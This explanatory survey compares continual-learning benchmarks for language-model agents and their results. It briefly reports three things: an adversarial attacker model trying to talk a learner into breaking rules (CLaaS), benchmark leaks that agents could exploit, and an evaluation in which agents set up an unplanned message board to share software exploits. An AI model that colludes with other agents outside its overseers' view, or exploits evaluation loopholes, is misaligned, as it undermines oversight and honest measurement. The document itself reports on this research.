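The last column can be calculated from the two before it because TRACE divides backward transfer by the number of tasks rather than by that number minus one. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, learned each dataset about as well as full training did but then lost most of what it had learned. Replay prevented any net loss, but it also mixed in general instruction data, which may have helped.

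TRACE keeps most of the older conventions. Each dataset arrives once, the learner is told where it ends, and none of the scores measures computation. All 40,000 training examples would fit on a laptop, so storing a tenth of them saves very little space. Researchers still use the test, but not always in the same form. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) runs the datasets in two fixed orders, while *SAE-FD* (2026) uses one fixed order and describes a version with 500 test examples per dataset instead of the original 2,000.

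### Continued pretraining

Developers face a more practical version of the problem when they want to train an existing model on text that has accumulated since its initial training. By then the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, has usually fallen close to zero, so the model would learn little from the new text. Raising the rate again, called re-warming, lets the model learn but can make it forget what it learned earlier. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* studied this trade-off on a model with 410 million weights.

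*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) combined replay with re-warming the learning rate and then decaying it again, and tested this on weak and strong changes in the data. Its replay is "compute-equivalent", meaning that old text replaces some of the new text, so the total stays the same. With a total of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 5% replay, the model would train on 95 billion new tokens and five billion old ones. Few class-incremental tests count replay toward a fixed amount of computation in this way.

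To decay the learning rate to near zero at a planned step, the developer also has to know when the data will end, so that step works like a task boundary. The 2024 paper therefore also examined "infinite" schedules, which are meant to allow any number of later updates.

A newer benchmark, TiC-LM, uses a much longer stream. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), models continue pretraining on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in chronological order, and are tested on both recent and earlier knowledge. Subjects can recur and facts can change in such a stream, and researchers don't have to invent the order. Other benchmarks still use sequences of datasets. The same survey lists CoIN, which trains models that handle both pictures and text on ten datasets in turn.

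### Continual Learning Bench: does experience help?

Sequences of unrelated datasets mostly test whether a model retains what it learned, and give it little opportunity to use earlier problems to get better at later ones. Asawa gives the example of a series of competition mathematics problems, where there is no reason to expect that solving the first will help with the second.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) instead uses sequences of related problems with a hidden structure that a system can discover only through experience. The problems cover six domains: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Two or three experts in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help in solving them.

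In the database domain, an agent (a model that can act through software tools) answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews. Table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the conventions should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, a migration introduces the real drift that class-incremental tests exclude. It renames tables and changes data formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

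To separate learning from initial ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory reset before every problem. The gain on problem $t$ is

$$g_t=r_t^{\text{with experience}}-r_t^{\text{without}}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward. Domains use different reward scales, so the benchmark also reports the share of the possible improvement that a system achieved:

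$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r^{\text{with}}-\bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{without}}}$$

The bars denote averages over the sequence, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. If the maximum is 1, a system that scores 0.5 without experience and 0.6 with it has a normalized gain of 20%. Normalized reward uses the same formula, but its baseline is the score of a fixed reference model, GPT-5.4, instead of the system's own score without experience.

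Some of the results were:

| System | Model | Normalized reward, % | Normalized gain, % | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
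| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |

Claude Code, an agent program, compresses its conversation as it grows. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, ACE maintains a written playbook, and the notepad system edits its own notes. Keeping the whole history in context gave the highest reward and gain, ahead of every dedicated memory system.

The full history's advantage over Mem0 is less clear than the ranking suggests. With GPT-5.4, the two had almost the same gain at the same price. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench*, whose figures differ slightly from the paper's, shows a higher gain for Mem0 (22.4%) than for the full history (18.9%). ACE did poorly on both measures and cost the most.

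Gain can also overstate how good a system is if it performs badly without its memory. The notepad system recovered 18.2% of its possible improvement but ended only slightly above the reference model's score without memory, so its own score without memory must have been low. Asawa and colleagues therefore report reward as well.

The sequences are fairly short, ranging from 12 sales forecasts to 120 hands of poker, which favours keeping the full history. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) argues that this does not remain the best mechanism over a long transcript, because the model has to read more and more text and the cost keeps growing. If each problem adds the same amount of text and the model rereads the history once per problem, 40 problems require $40\times41/2=820$ units of reading. The paper's 174 questions about Formula 1 racing would require 15,225, nearly 19 times as many.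 Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but the cost still grows. Asawa also acknowledges that longer sequences might expose the limits of keeping the full history.

### Newer models and mixed streams

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems. Other groups have run the problems with newer models, but under different conditions. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) mixed all 301 problems from the six domains with 97 simulated bank-customer conversations. The problems came in random order, except that each domain kept its internal sequence, and the system received no domain labels.

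They compared four arrangements. The first has no memory, and the second keeps one history for everything. In the third, a language model called a router reads each new problem and decides which of several separate histories to use, or whether to start another. In the fourth, the router can also choose among five memory systems. Normalized rewards were:

| Model | No memory | One history | Separate histories | Choice of memory systems |
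|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

Keeping one shared history worked best when each domain ran separately, but on the mixed stream its average gain over no memory was only 0.015, and it made Opus 5 slightly worse. The ranking from the separate runs therefore depended on the experimenter having sorted the experience by domain.

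Part of the collapse may have come from the single history having less total memory than the separate ones. Each history could hold 100,000 tokens, so the single history had that much room for all seven domains, while the separate histories had that much for each domain. A test with equal total memory would show how much of the improvement comes from the sorting.

The lack of labels was also only a minor obstacle. Each domain has its own style of prompt and answer format, and the router's grouping of problems matched one based on the true labels in 91% of cases. Using the label-based grouping instead raised the reward by at most 0.071. Separating the experience would be harder if the problems looked alike but followed different rules.

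Philip and colleagues also selected their five memory systems during earlier experiments on the same benchmark. They fixed the selection before the final runs, but they still had the advantage of having seen the problems. Three of the five are statistical tools for the kinds of numerical data found in the benchmark's forecasting and monitoring domains.

While preparing, they found two leaks in the benchmark's first release. In the software domain, an agent could find later fixes in the project's stored history, and the official tests were in place before it started work. In the sales domain, files that an agent saved remained available for later problems, which gave it a memory outside the system under test. They closed both leaks, so their results on these domains are not strictly comparable with the original ones.

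In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) returned to separate domains and examined the quality of stored notes. They removed one stored claim at a time and measured the effect on performance on later problems. In four existing systems, between about 12% and 33% of stored claims made later performance worse. They counted a claim as harmful only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect was negative, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such high rates.

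Their own system, RIKA, stores a claim immediately if the environment has directly confirmed it, but stores a generalization only once later experience provides enough support. RIKA beat the full history overall with all four models tested, for example by 0.232 to 0.183 with GPT-5.4. Dedicated memory can therefore beat a full history on this benchmark, contrary to the original result. But on radio monitoring with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RIKA scored 0.234 and the full history scored 0.518.

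### Continual-ARC: skills that return

The problems in these tests are related, but each appears only once. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a stream in which the same skill returns with new material. It uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. A program generates new grids for each rule, so a learner cannot succeed by remembering an earlier answer.

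The main stream has 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, with eight puzzles for each rule. Up to four rules are active at once. A rule stays active for about three of its puzzles on average, then is inactive for about 30 puzzles before it can return. New rules appear throughout the first half of the stream.

The learner pays one point for each wrong answer and one for each worked example it requests, up to eight of each. If it fails, it pays the full 16 points. Let $U$ be the average share of this budget that a learner spends, $U_0$ the share it spends when its memory is wiped before every puzzle, and $U^*$ the share it would spend if it paid the usual amount for a rule's first puzzle and nothing after that. The share learned is

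$$L=\frac{U_0-U}{U_0-U^*}$$

If the three values are 25%, 40% and 10%, the learner achieved half the possible saving. Like normalized gain, this measure corrects for initial ability. After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the learner and measure its savings on new puzzles with familiar rules and on puzzles with unfamiliar rules.

The table shows these savings for Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, as a share of what it spent without memory:

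| What the learner keeps | Familiar rules | Unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in a standard agent program | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Every worked example it has paid for | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| A tested computer program for each rule | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The standard agent program did worse than storing the worked examples. Tests with a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, showed one reason. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but the agent program displayed only six notes at a time and selected them before receiving the next puzzle, so the right rule was available only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle type returned. With explicit instructions to write, check and reuse programs, GLM's saving on familiar rules reached 0.74.

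Only training Qwen's weights measurably helped it with unfamiliar rules. GLM, which had access to expert guidance, provided the replies it would have given in Qwen's situation, and training adjusted Qwen's weights to make those replies more likely. When GLM instead passed on its knowledge as notes, they did not measurably help Qwen with unfamiliar rules.

Part of the improvement also came from better use of the agent program. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in that program and 31 in a simpler set-up. After training it solved 47 to 52, more than in either set-up before, so it must also have learned something more general. These results show that weight updates can give a model knowledge that applies to new puzzles, but they don't show that a model can produce such updates from its own experience.

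Continual-ARC gives the learner an identifier for the rule behind each puzzle, which makes it easy to store and retrieve the right notes. Every system receives the same puzzles in the same order. Using feedback lowers a system's score, but using more computation does not. The rules never change, so the learner never has to discard an old answer.

### CLaaS: a stream that responds to the learner

The streams above are fixed in advance, even if the learner's actions affect what it sees within a problem. *CLDyB* varies the stream by searching for tasks and task orders that are difficult for the method being tested. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the stream during learning.

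The learner is Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. It must follow a set of complicated rules while another model tries to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changes its approach as the learner improves. Before any learning, the attacker lowers the learner's rate of compliance from 54.3% to 27.2%.

The stream has 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. CLaaS stores the learner's conversations in a replay buffer along with a score for each, and updates the learner's weights while it continues to work. Results, in per cent, were:

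| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Past examples in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| Weight updates, PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Weight updates, self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Self-distillation also uses written feedback from the environment, so it learns from more than a single score. Past examples in the context did not help, which is nearly the opposite of the first results from Continual Learning Bench. The two tests used very different models and problems, so the contrast does not show that one mechanism is generally better.

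Replay mattered here too, but for a different reason than in class-incremental tests. It let the learner extract more from each conversation. With one of the algorithms, performance improved as the limit on how long a conversation could remain in use rose to 25 updates. Higher limits made training unstable because the old conversations no longer matched the learner's current behaviour.

An attacker that adapts makes the test more realistic but makes scores harder to compare, because a learner that improves quickly faces different attacks from one that does not. The groups of 20 still impose a task structure, because training catches up with the stored data at the end of each group. The weight updates ran on a separate graphics processor, which the learner that used examples in context did not need.

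In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They say an agent should learn throughout one uninterrupted life, without task labels, task boundaries or resets that undo its earlier actions, and within stated limits on storage, model size and computation. They list ten desirable properties and know of no published evaluation in which one agent has them all.

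### Which conventions remain, and which are new?

The newer tests have each dropped some of the old conventions:

| Test | Order | Boundaries | Does old material return? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | One or two fixed orders | Known | No | Not scored |
| Continual Learning Bench | Can vary between runs | Domains separate, changes within them unannounced | Shared structure, but new problems | Cost reported, no limit |
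| Mixed stream by Philip and colleagues | Random mixture | No labels, but prompts differ | Domains return irregularly | Cost reported |
| Continual-ARC | One fixed stream | Rule identified every time | Yes, after varying gaps | Not scored |
| CLaaS | Three shuffles | Five groups | New scenarios of the same kind | No limit |

None of these tests combines irregular recurrence, changing answers and a fixed compute budget. Reporting the cost in dollars is better than ignoring it, but prices depend on the provider and on discounts for repeated text. Reported costs also do not show which system would do best on the same budget.

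A new convention is to leave the model's weights fixed and compare ways of storing its experience. Continual Learning Bench accepts any kind of learner, but its first evaluation included no method that updates weights. *Routed Continual Learning* and RIKA also keep the weights fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests a fixed-weight model without memory and with each of two kinds of memory. In one experiment, the model without memory never solved 84 of 97 tasks. Storing its experience let it solve five of those 84, and storing instructions let it solve 22.

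This format is convenient because many of the strongest models are available only through paid services that do not give researchers access to the weights. It also suits companies that want to improve an agent without retraining a model. A fixed network cannot lose its general abilities, so these tests do not need to measure that loss as TRACE does. But a method that updates weights could show a high gain while ruining the model's ability to do mathematics. A fair comparison of notes with weight updates therefore needs to measure both the gain and any loss of general abilities.

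Agent programs are another source of variation. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests eleven model variants in four such programs, using 19 simulated office applications where the effects of earlier actions persist. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) also uses four programs, but its agents complete only two basic tasks before they attempt an advanced one. Success there may show only that an agent can combine two recent lessons, not that it can learn over months of use.

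### What laboratories say they are trying to measure

Philip and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, present continual learning as a problem of sharing experience among many agents, built by different teams, without changing how those agents work. One of their examples is an OpenAI security evaluation in which separate agents created an unplanned message board and used it to share ways to exploit software. They also treat such sharing as a risk, because a group of agents may achieve things that none could alone.

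CL-bench, from Tencent and Fudan University, has almost the same name as Continual Learning Bench but a narrower purpose. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, it tests whether a model can use new information in its context, such as the laws of a fictional country or the rules of an invented game. An agent that learns from notes needs this skill, but the benchmark does not measure what a system retains from one problem to the next.

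Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* podcast page, they think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm. His claim is about learning in the weights, and the new agent benchmarks have produced the least evidence on that kind of learning.
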